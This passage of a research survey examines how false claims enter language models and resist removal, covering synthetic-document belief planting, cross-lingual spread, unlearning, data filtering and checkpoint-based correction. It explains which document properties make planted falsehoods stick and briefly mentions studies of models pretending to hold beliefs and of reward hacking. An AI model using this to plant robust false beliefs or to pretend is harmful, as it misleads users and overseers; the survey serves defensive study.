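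| First fact taught through | Ten later facts taught through repeated statements | Ten later facts taught through varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied wording made the first fact easier to use, but it did not make the fact last longer. How long it lasted depended on how the model learned the next ten facts. So a developer cannot predict from the false documents alone how long a false claim will survive.

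A model can also stop repeating an exact figure but keep a rough impression of it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. As training continued, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. But errors on checks of whether the reported count exceeded 50 or 100 rose slightly, from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, so the problem would have looked almost gone to anyone searching only for "183". Models trained on neutral text also failed 68 of these checks, so the posts explain only part of the error.

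### Erased or only harder to recall

A claim that no longer appears in a model's answers may still have left a trace in its weights. Suppose a model would give $4.2 billion a probability of 0.1% if it had never read about Norvane. Training raises this to 90%, and later training lowers it to 5%. The figure now appears in only one answer in 20, but it is still 50 times as likely as it would have been without the false pages. The share of the original gain that remains, on a logarithmic scale, is

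> (log 0.05 − log 0.001) / (log 0.9 − log 0.001) ≈ 58%

O'Neill and colleagues made the same calculation for whole statements of their invented facts. After teaching a model 20 facts in sequence through repeated statements, they found 54 cases in which it failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69% of the gain remained. This is good evidence that a model can retain some trace of a fact even when it fails to answer questions about it. It is weaker evidence that usable knowledge survived, because training on repeated statements makes a model good at reciting a sentence but bad at using the information in it.

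*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports restoring a language model's recall of facts it seemed to have lost. Fine-tuning the model on new facts had caused its recall of older ones to collapse. The researchers removed the strongest single direction from each change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, and recall of the old facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect. Evidently the model had retained the old facts, and the new training had blocked access to them. However, the model had already learned these facts before fine-tuning, and a false claim that appeared on a few hundred pages of training data might be less robust.

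False claims can also continue to affect a model after direct correction. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models gave the true capitals again, but favored them much less strongly than models that had never learned the false ones. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so in 125 of 165 trials, compared with 72 for the other models.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern: fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour quickly, while the internal representations behind it change slowly. Its experiments also show that suppression can be fairly robust. The researchers trained networks on an artificial grammar, removed some of its rules during fine-tuning, then prompted the networks with text that used the removed rules. At the top level of the grammar, most valid continuations still followed the remaining rules. A suppressed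 claim may therefore stay suppressed even when a prompt refers to it, but its absence from ordinary answers does not show that later training has erased it.

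## How a false claim reappears in new contexts

A model that trains on 1,000 differently worded pages about Norvane has to predict the false revenue figure after many different phrasings. The weight changes that improve its predictions on most of those pages link the company to the figure, rather than one phrase to the next. The model can then use that link to answer a question about Norvane's size, even if the question never mentions revenue and resembles no training page.

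The link also depends on how the model learned the claim. Training on varied text may give a model several ways to retrieve the same claim, which would fit O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models trained on varied examples could both recite a fact and use it.

A false claim may also change a model's answers on related topics. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that learns that a new planet was discovered in 2025 might also predict new astronomy textbooks in 2026. Similarly, a model that has learned the $4.2 billion figure might describe Norvane as one of the largest freight companies, even if no page contained that claim.

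### Three measures of belief depth

The fullest study of how far a planted claim spreads is *Believe It or Not*, by Stewart Slocum and colleagues. They measured "belief depth", the degree to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The claims fell into four groups:

- egregious falsehoods, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F)
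- subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane
- false events from before the model's training cutoff (the date after which no text entered its training data), such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV Golf tour in 2022
- false events from after the cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025

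The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim. Prompting put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Mechanistic editing used AlphaEdit, a program that calculates a change to the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another model wrote articles, textbook passages and papers as though the claim were true, and the researchers trained Llama on them as if they were web pages. They used 40,000 of these documents per claim, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

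The researchers first measured whether models used the claim in related work. For the cake claim, they asked the models for smart-oven software, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted and document-trained models often used the planted claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregious, while edited models mostly did not. A judging model classified the answers, and the researchers left out any that did not clearly fit the true or the false version. The resulting rates therefore overstate how often a claim affects a task.

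One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, a pattern supposedly discovered by an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the document-trained model cited Marconi and wrote code containing the ratios 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618. It also cited her when recommending psychology courses for a finance degree, and drew on other parts of the invented story when estimating the tuition revenue of graduate programmes.

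The invented research is better evidence than the ratios, which prove little alone because traders really do use them and the edited model also put them in its plan. The document-trained model estimated tuition at $66 million, while the prompted and edited models estimated about $23 million. The false claim does not explain this gap, because the prompted model used it too.

The second measure was whether models kept a false claim when challenged. The researchers told models they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked them to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept their claims, while prompted models often gave them up. One planted claim was that in 2022 Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections. After the warning about false training, the prompted model correctly answered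 that voters had rejected it, but the document-trained model repeated the false result and invented a margin of 52% to 48%.

More reasoning did not help much either. In tests on Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, no way of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the planted claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Asking a model to think carefully about Norvane's revenue is therefore a poor check on the figure. Outside evidence worked better, and models became much less likely to give the false account when a simulated web search returned an accurate one. But false search results swayed the unmodified model about as strongly, so this shows that models rely heavily on search results, not that the planted claims were weak.

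The third measure was how closely the planted claims resembled genuine knowledge inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find any signal that separated the two. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed all five events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

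A probe that flags a false claim does not show that the model represents the claim as false, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their unusually frequent use of words of surprise. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a similar result from a different method, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear when a document-trained model processed a false claim, unless it was the claim the model had been trained on.

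### Why varied documents worked

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model still has its original knowledge and can return to it under pressure. Training on documents does change them, but that is not enough on its own, since mechanistic editing changes them too. AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short answer, so the researchers had to split each claim's detailed background story into separate one-sentence edits, which often lost the connections between them. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help. A single figure such as Norvane's revenue would suit AlphaEdit better than the stories did, so the comparison may understate what editing can do with a number.

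To test what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to write them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it greatly increased their use of the claim in tasks and estimates. A developer who only asks a model for Norvane's revenue therefore cannot tell how much the figure will affect its other work.

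Documents also taught a claim more effectively when they agreed with one another and stated it directly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference, which suggests that an obscure site could teach a model Norvane's figure about as well as a respected newspaper. Models usually learned a planted claim from between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Norvane's 1,000 pages fall short of that range, but many of the planted claims had to replace something the model had already learned, while nothing contradicted the $4.2 billion figure before the restatement.

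Claims that contradict basic knowledge stayed brittle. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably because much of what the model learned in pretraining depends on the correct law, and 40,000 documents do not replace all of it. The model's initial preference between the false and true answers predicted well how fully it would adopt a claim, explaining nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. The claim that Norvane had revenue of $4.2 billion does not have this weakness, because it contradicts no law of physics or well-known event.

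To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending that a claim was true, the researchers compared them with a model told to pretend, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The model told to pretend dropped subtle claims and false past events much more often than the document-trained models did. This makes pretending a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

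Other experiments found shallower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in practical tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. Both experiments tried to instil attitudes or general views, whereas Slocum and colleagues planted specific factual claims and note that their results may not extend to values. Norvane's figure is more like the claims they planted, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that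 every learned falsehood affects every task.

*Believe It or Not* planted its false claims through deliberate fine-tuning, which is its largest limitation. Half of the training documents repeated one claim, a concentration that ordinary web data would never have. Such training can make a claim appear in answers where it is irrelevant. One model, trained on the false claim that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had excellent trial results, mentioned the drug when asked how US regulators generally assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Mixing in web pages reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also found that training a model on a single false fact weakened its ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often a claim from pretraining would appear in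 unrelated answers.

### From one language to another

Slocum and colleagues wrote their documents only in English, then asked about the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Models gave the false version about as often as they did in English. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Paths Not Taken* that models process questions in other languages with recall machinery centred on English, then translate the answer. This would explain how a claim learned only in English can appear in answers in other languages.

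In *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2025) tested whether false claims learned in one language reappear in others. They started with 100 real news abstracts and added a falsehood to each. One story about an exhibition of AI art at New York's Museum of Modern Art gained the claim that some works contained subliminal messages. A model expanded each true abstract into 100 articles and each false one into 20. The true articles stayed in English, while the false ones were in English or one of eight other languages. German, French, Chinese and Russian have plenty of text online, while Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian have little. Lu and Koehn trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each with false articles in a different language, then asked each copy 100 questions about the falsehoods, in all nine languages.

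Models repeated the false information most often when the question was in the same language as the false articles, in at least 60 of 100 answers. When the languages differed, the count was often above 40 if both had plenty of text online, and typically above 20 if either had little. A model trained only on the true articles produced almost no false answers. According to the paper, questions in English produced at least 20 false answers regardless of the articles' language, but this conflicts with its Hausa example, which has 82 false answers to questions in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language. Spread between languages was clearly common, but the exact minimum number of false answers is uncertain.

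The wording of the questions may also have raised the number of false answers. The museum question, for example, asks what "controversial discovery" people had made about the artworks, which makes the false story a more likely answer. The clean model gave almost no false answers, which shows that the wording could not produce the specific falsehoods by itself, but a neutral question about the exhibition might have produced them less often.

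### Unlearning in one language

Lu and Koehn next tried to remove the falsehoods by training the models to minimise

> average penalty on true articles − average penalty on false articles

Lowering this quantity makes the true articles more probable and the false ones less probable. The forget set contained newly written false articles in English, in the language of the original false articles, in 20 languages outside the original nine, or in an even mix of English and the original language. The researchers stopped early if the quality of answers about the true news fell by more than 20%.

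When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in all the question languages. The table shows the change in false answers when the articles were in another language. Its last two columns exclude English and the original language.

| Language of the forget set | Questions in English | Questions in the original language | Questions in other languages with much text | Questions in other languages with little text |
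|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| Original language of the false articles | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 languages outside the original nine | +30% | Not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half original language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

A developer who unlearned a German falsehood in English and tested only in English would see a 90% improvement, but could miss that almost half of the false answers in German remained. The 55% reduction in German came early, and further training did not improve on it. Unlearning in 20 other languages increased the number of false answers, although percentages can make small changes look dramatic. For example, a rise of 117% would take 20 false answers to about 43.

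The language of the models' replies may help explain these differences. Models mostly answered questions in widely used languages in English or in the language of the question. Questions in languages with little text more often drew replies in the language of the false articles, perhaps because they reached the original training text more directly. This could be why unlearning in English helped with the first group and unlearning in the original language helped with the second. Lu and Koehn also suggest that multilingual unlearning "pushes" information into other languages, but they observed only the rise in false answers, not the movement itself.

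Some of the apparent forgetting may have been damage to the model's general abilities. When the procedure was repeated on a chat version of the model, unlearning in the original language cut accuracy on general questions from 0.77 to 0.30 in Chinese and from 0.92 to 0.67 in English. The combined method left both scores almost unchanged, which makes its success more convincing.

The combined method requires knowing which language the model learned the claim in. Lu and Koehn found a way to identify it by measuring the model's perplexity on the false articles in each language. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as prediction gets worse. The Armenian articles had a perplexity of 1.09 for a model trained on them, compared with 3.43 for a model that was not. A developer could compare translations of the Norvane story in the same way if they had a clean model for reference.

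The main limit of these results, as with those of Slocum and colleagues, is that Lu and Koehn planted the claims by fine-tuning an existing model. They also used only one source language per model, whereas real false stories often circulate in several at once. But later work on unlearning in general supports the warning about testing in one language. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 languages and found that fewer than 20% of routes to the information through other languages were blocked as fully as the route through the language used for unlearning. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) found that, for each of the eight starting languages it examined, including German and English, some information inaccessible in one language remained available in others.

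According to *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), the effect that unlearning in one language has on a second does not predict the effect that unlearning in the second has on the first. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer between languages depended on how closely they were related, their scripts and their share of the pretraining data. The study also found that adjusting the model's internal activity restored much of the "unlearned" knowledge across languages, without showing the model the removed data again.

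### Norvane's figure in four new places

Suppose an analyst at a bank uses the contaminated model to review Norvane and supplies an operating profit of $210 million and debt of $1.24 billion. The model fills in the revenue from its weights. These invented results show how the false figure could enter four pieces of work:

| Piece of work | With the false figure | With the correct figure | Support from experiments |
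|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | 5.0% | 6.8% | Partial: planted claims entered multi-step estimates |
| Ranking against a rival with revenue of $3.8 billion | Norvane is larger | Norvane is smaller | Mostly inference |
| Credit summary in German | 4,2 Mrd. US-Dollar | 3,1 Mrd. US-Dollar | Good for answers in German; inference for a credit summary |
| Spreadsheet formula for debt as a share of revenue | =1240/4200, or 30% | =1240/3100, or 40% | Partial: planted claims entered program code; inference for spreadsheets |

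A search of this work for "$4.2 billion" would find nothing, because the German summary uses a decimal comma and an abbreviation, the formula gives revenue in millions, and the margin and ranking do not contain the figure. The false figure makes Norvane look less profitable but also less indebted, so the errors are not consistently favorable or unfavorable to the company.

The German summary has the strongest support because Lu and Koehn tested German directly, though their questions were about news stories. For the margin and the formula, the closest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who tested estimates and code. Their claims came with detailed stories, and a bare revenue figure may not spread as readily. All four rows also rest on the assumption that a figure learned from scattered pages in pretraining behaves like one planted by concentrated fine-tuning, which neither group tested.

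No experiment covered here tested whether a model would rank companies by a planted figure. The closest evidence is Tian and Rizoiu's study of a claim about arson in Australia, in which the model almost stopped giving the exact count but still wrongly put it above 50 or 100. By analogy, a model might stop giving the "$4.2 billion" figure but still rank Norvane above its rival.

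## Deleting the text and training again

The most thorough way to remove Norvane's $4.2 billion figure is to find and delete every document that contains it, then retrain the model. But the new model can still learn the figure from any document that nobody found.

### Retrained models that completed deleted text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried this remedy on a small scale. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these 50-token sequences, and the largest completed 175,813.

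For each model, the researchers deleted the completed sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Their mildest filter deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. Stricter filters deleted any passage that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. After exact filtering, the retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. After the 5-token filter, they completed about 1%. Model size made little difference to these rates. The 10-token filter kept 98% of the training tokens, while the 5-token filter kept only 69%.

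The retrained models could complete these sequences because the data still contained much of the same text in other forms. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving sequences at random and found that each had near-duplicates in the original data that exact filtering had missed. One surviving sequence, from a website about surnames, contained a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and another contained the same question about the English Ragsdale family. A model trained on many such pages can fill in the template for any surname. Other sequences survived because the data still contained shorter pieces of them. The few that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model trained on different data could often complete too.

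The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often a false claim would survive retraining. The researchers tested only the openings of documents, which on the web are often templates. Completing a passage word for word is also different from learning a claim. A model can finish the McSweeney sentence without having learned anything about the family, and it can give Norvane's revenue as $4.2 billion without being able to reproduce any article that said so. The experiment is better evidence that deleting only exact matches leaves behind enough similar text to teach a model much of what was in the deleted passages.

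Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reassemble a text from altered copies. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with 500 million weights could complete one of the originals exactly after fine-tuning on copies of it in which half the tokens had been replaced at random. Larger models generally did better.

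Pages about Norvane could likewise supply the false figure in pieces. A page that gives the company's operating profit as $210 million and its profit margin as 5% implies revenue of $4.2 billion without stating it. Liu and colleagues tested copying, not arithmetic, so it is unclear whether a model would learn the figure from such a page. But a search for "$4.2 billion" would miss the page.

### Thirty pages out of 1,000

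Suppose 1,000 pages contain the false figure and the developer's filter finds 97% of them. The developer deletes those 970 pages and retrains on data that still include the other 30.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, tested how well the effects of bad data can be removed when developers find only part of it. They added a small pattern of white pixels to between 0.2% and 2% of the training images for image classifiers, which taught the classifiers to give any image with that pattern the same wrong label. They varied how many of the altered images the developer had found, from one to all. On average, retraining without the images found removed only 41% of the pattern's effect. A method that instead weakened the weights most closely tied to those images, without retraining, removed 94%.

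Retraining did worse because the new model learns from all the remaining data, including the bad images nobody found. The average includes cases in which the developer had found almost none of the bad images, so it does not predict the result of finding 97% of them. A pattern of white pixels is also like a trigger phrase, because the model cannot learn what it should mean from anything else in the data.

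Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a similar weakness in a small language model. They took a set of children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish ones so that the model wouldn't learn Spanish. When the filter missed even a few, the model quickly became better at predicting Spanish. The leftover stories are unusually effective at teaching Spanish because they all repeat the same common words. Leftover Norvane pages are somewhat similar, since they all repeat the same number.

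The effect of 30 pages depends partly on what else the training data contains about Norvane's revenue. The table assumes that 250 pages give the correct figure and that 200 of those also mention the old one, as news of a restatement usually does.

| Data used for training | Pages with the false figure | Pages with the correct figure | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
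| 970 false pages deleted | 30 | 250 | 11% |
| 970 false pages and 200 corrections deleted | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| 970 false pages deleted, no corrections published yet | 30 | 0 | 100% |

Churina and colleagues found that models gave false answers several times as often when half the passages on a question were false as when a tenth were. If the same held here, a developer who kept the corrections would do far better than one who deleted every page containing "$4.2 billion". However, Churina and colleagues trained their models only on passages about the tested questions, while a web-scale model might be trained on these pages once, among billions of others.

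The experiments on planted claims don't provide a threshold either. They needed anywhere from just over 100 documents to several thousand, but they differed in what they planted, how concentrated the training was and what they counted as success. Thirty documents is below that range, which is encouraging, but even a single document sometimes had an effect, and nobody can yet say in general whether 30 is few enough.

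The leftover pages are also unlikely to be typical. A filter tends to miss tables, translations and paraphrases, so the 30 pages may state the figure in unusually varied ways. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples make a fact easier for a model to use. The model may also train on some of the pages more than once, because developers often repeat text they consider high quality. The 97% is itself an estimate, based on a sample of false pages that the developer must gather independently of the filter. Pages that are hard for the filter to find are likely to be missing from that sample too.

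### Choosing what to delete

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, August 2026) studied how to turn a general request into a forget set. The requests were to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books, and the researchers first measured how far the text of these works had spread. Lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a program file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one collection of training data, at least 147 documents contained matching passages, and a developer who deleted only lyrics pages would have missed most of them.

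Some matching text was older than the work. About 20% of a recent song by The Weeknd matched a collection that predated the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Norvane's equivalent would be older articles about freight companies with revenue of around $4 billion. These articles don't mention Norvane, but they could make $4.2 billion a plausible guess for a model that was never trained on a page about the company.

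Jha and colleagues compared several automatic ways to build the list. Two used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by how many of the request's words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. Another looked for exact matches with infini-gram mini, the search index that Xu and colleagues built. For comparison, they also made an ideal list from the same passages they would later use in the test. They gave each list to an unlearning procedure and measured how many passages the model could still reproduce, both from the 50 requested works and from others it was supposed to keep.

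| Forget set | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works | Fall in reproducible passages, other works |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search of pretraining data | 21% | 23% |
| BM25 search of later-stage data | 21% | 26% |
| Exact-match search of later-stage data | 22% | 26% |
| The test passages themselves | 99% | 86% |

These are averages over six models for one unlearning procedure. The lists built by searching did slightly more damage to the works the model should have kept than to those it should have lost. In three of the models, the same BM25 lists reduced the requested passages by 10% with one unlearning procedure and by 98% with another, although the second also removed most of the other works. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a list is good by reading it, and has to test the resulting model.

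Much of this collateral damage probably came from the unlearning procedures, and retraining on filtered data would avoid that part. But retraining also does damage, because the new model never learns any true information that was on the deleted pages. Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. At those rates, a Norvane filter would catch 980 of the 1,000 false pages and also delete about 1,250 harmless ones, probably including news of the restatement.

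### Filtering a whole topic before training

That classifier came from the project that provides the strongest case for deletion. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared those trained on filtered data with those trained on unfiltered data.

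The filter had two stages. The first looked for documents containing at least two technical terms from a list that another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples could select which flagged documents to delete. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

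The researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little. In the main stage of training, they deleted every document that the word list flagged, 8.4% of the total. In the final stage, which used higher-quality text, a strict version of the filter also deleted every flagged document, while a milder version kept those that the classifier labeled harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous-biology questions that couldn't be answered from the wording of multiple-choice options, and they did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models that had received safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened those safeguards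 but did not bring back the knowledge that filtering had kept out. This is good evidence that unwanted knowledge is much less likely to resurface if it is filtered out before training than if safeguards are added afterward.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It works less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Norvane's revenue is a precise fact that few pages mention. But the filter O'Brien and colleagues used removed a topic, so it did not have to separate true statements from false ones. A filter for the false figure has to keep an article that says revenue was $3.1 billion and delete a nearly identical one that says $4.2 billion.

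The developer could copy their approach more closely by deleting every page about Norvane's finances. This would probably leave fewer than 30 false pages, because the filter could also catch pages that don't contain the figure. The resulting model would have learned neither revenue figure and would have to rely on retrieval. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They counted this as a weakness, since a search tool could supply the dangerous information. This ability would help in Norvane's case if the tool found the restated accounts, but the model could just as easily use an old page with the wrong figure.

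The experiments covered one subject, used mostly multiple-choice questions, and tested models that had not gone through chat training. Filtering also has to happen before training, when the developer may not know that a claim is false. Nobody outside Norvane would have known to filter out its reported revenue before the fraud came to light.

### Cheaper routes and what they require

Retraining takes so much computation that researchers have looked for ways to get the same result with less. The methods below require the developer to prepare before anyone knows which documents are bad.

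One method is to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the model reached the first bad document, and repeat the training from there without the bad documents. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that this can be exact. The training software had recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds, the size of each adjustment and the points at which it updated the weights. The replay replaced the deleted examples with blank entries that had no effect on the weights. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched its counterpart from a separate run in which the deleted examples also had no effect.

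The records took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But a developer who did not keep them cannot reconstruct them later, and the replay has to use the same software and type of hardware. The tests used a single processor and at most about 20,000 training examples, far less than commercial pretraining uses.

The method saves little when the bad documents are scattered. If *m* documents sit at random positions in the training run, the share of the run that the developer must expect to repeat is about

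> *m* / (*m* + 1)

For one document this is half the run, for 20 it is 95%, and for the 970 Norvane pages it is 99.9%, which is practically the same as retraining. In the test with 2.8 billion weights, 5% of the examples were bad, and the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay is much more useful when all the bad documents came late in training, for example in a recent update. Even an exact replay removes only the documents on the list, so the model would learn the figure again from the other 30 pages.

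A different use of checkpoints avoids repeating the training. *Revisiting the Past* describes a method that fine-tunes an old checkpoint on the false documents and measures how its weights change. The developer then subtracts that change from the current model:

> corrected weights = current weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the false documents − checkpoint before)

The number α controls how much to subtract. The compute needed depends on the number of false documents rather than the size of the whole dataset, so this method takes far less than retraining.

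The researchers tested this on false documents about well-known people and other entities. Training Llama 3.1 8B on those documents had lowered its accuracy on 1,051 questions from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting the estimated change raised accuracy to 64.0%, while the best of the other unlearning methods reached 49.2%. An older checkpoint worked nearly as well as a recent one in OLMo 2 7B, whose accuracy had fallen from 49.8% to 37.6%. Using a checkpoint from just before the false documents raised it to 47.8%, and using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier raised it to 45.7%. Old checkpoints worked less well in a test where the model had to forget fictional authors. The researchers suggest that false information changes the weights in an especially distinctive way.

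These results on misinformation are impressive, but the models had learned the correct facts first and then trained on the false documents in one block. Norvane's false pages are scattered through pretraining, and for years they were the only source for its revenue figure. Subtracting their effect might lower the probability of "$4.2 billion", but it could not supply a correct figure that the model had never learned.

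A third approach is to decide before training where the model will store certain knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small groups of extra weights, called modules, to a model and assigned each to a category such as virology or cybersecurity. When the model trained on text labelled as virology, the virology module always learned from it. Deleting the module afterwards removed much of what the model had learned about the subject.

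Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plainer account of the same work, says that the general-purpose weights are frozen while a module learns. But in the paper's main experiment, on a model with 800 million weights, the general-purpose weights still learned from about half of the specialised batches. Deleting a module nevertheless worked about as well as filtering out the category before training, in models of up to 5 billion weights. Neither method removed everything. In a test on children's stories, a model without the relevant module still predicted one "forgotten" topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. The figure for a filtered model was 65%, presumably because much of what a model learns from other stories also helps it predict that topic.

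Modules could help with the 30 missed pages. Roland and colleagues found that when some of the specialised text had no label, their method removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. Shilov and colleagues saw the same advantage with a related method that sets aside part of a model's existing weights. In their experiments, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, so deleting those weights also removed much of what the model had learned from that text. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

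But a developer has to choose the categories before training, and cannot create a module for every claim that might later turn out to be false. A module for company accounts would contain Norvane's false figure, but deleting that module would also remove the model's information about every other company's accounts. Anthropic says it has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

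### How an older model can bring a claim back

After a developer deletes a false claim from its training data, the claim can return in new text written by the developer's previous model. Users publish some of what that model writes, and developers also use older models to write training examples for newer ones.

The experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Lu and Koehn are good evidence that models learn false claims from text written by other models. Jha and colleagues also list synthetic examples as one of the places where text from songs and books appears in training data. It is harder to say how often a deleted claim returns this way in practice, because the experiments planted the false text deliberately and people can rarely tell which model wrote a web page.

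A small amount of such text could undo much of the developer's work. Suppose the old model gives the false figure 85% of the time, and people publish 200 company profiles of Norvane that it wrote. That would add 170 false pages to the next collection of web data, more than five times as many as the filter missed. A list of the original 1,000 pages would not include any of them, and a search for near-duplicates could miss them because the old model words each profile differently.

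The developer therefore has to repeat the search before each training run, on both new web data and synthetic training text. A simpler precaution for text that the developer generates itself is to put the restated accounts in the older model's prompt, so that the figure for Norvane's revenue does not have to come from the model's weights.

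## Removing a false claim from a trained model

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its weights. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the false pages but reverse the usual training objective, so the model gets worse at predicting them. Reversed training can work with only the false pages, while knowledge editing requires the developer to know what the model should output instead.

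### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the penalty −log *p* on each token. Gradient ascent raises that penalty on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

> L(gradient ascent) = average of log *p*(*y* given *x*) over the forget set

For Norvane, *x* could be "Norvane Freight reported revenue of" and *y* could be "$4.2 billion". Training backwards on a page is meant to roughly undo the effect of training on it.

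This loss is log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the false answer, and it has no lower limit. Cutting *p* from 1% to 0.01% reduces log *p* by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so the procedure can keep reducing the loss indefinitely. The updates also get larger as *p* falls. In a simple classifier, their size is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.1 when *p* is 90% and almost 1 when *p* is near zero. These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else.

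In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to Llama 2 7B. The model briefly resembled one that had never trained on the forget set. Its general ability then fell towards zero and it produced gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse.

A related method uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. At each point in the false pages, the developer compares the altered model's predictions for the next token with the original model's, and trains the altered model to make this quantity as large as possible:

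> KL divergence = sum over all tokens *t* of *p*(new)(*t*) × log [*p*(new)(*t*) / *p*(old)(*t*)]

Any change from the old prediction increases the divergence, whether or not it brings the model closer to the truth. Some papers instead use "KL" for gradient ascent plus a term that keeps the model close to the original on other text, so scores for "KL" in two papers may not be comparable.

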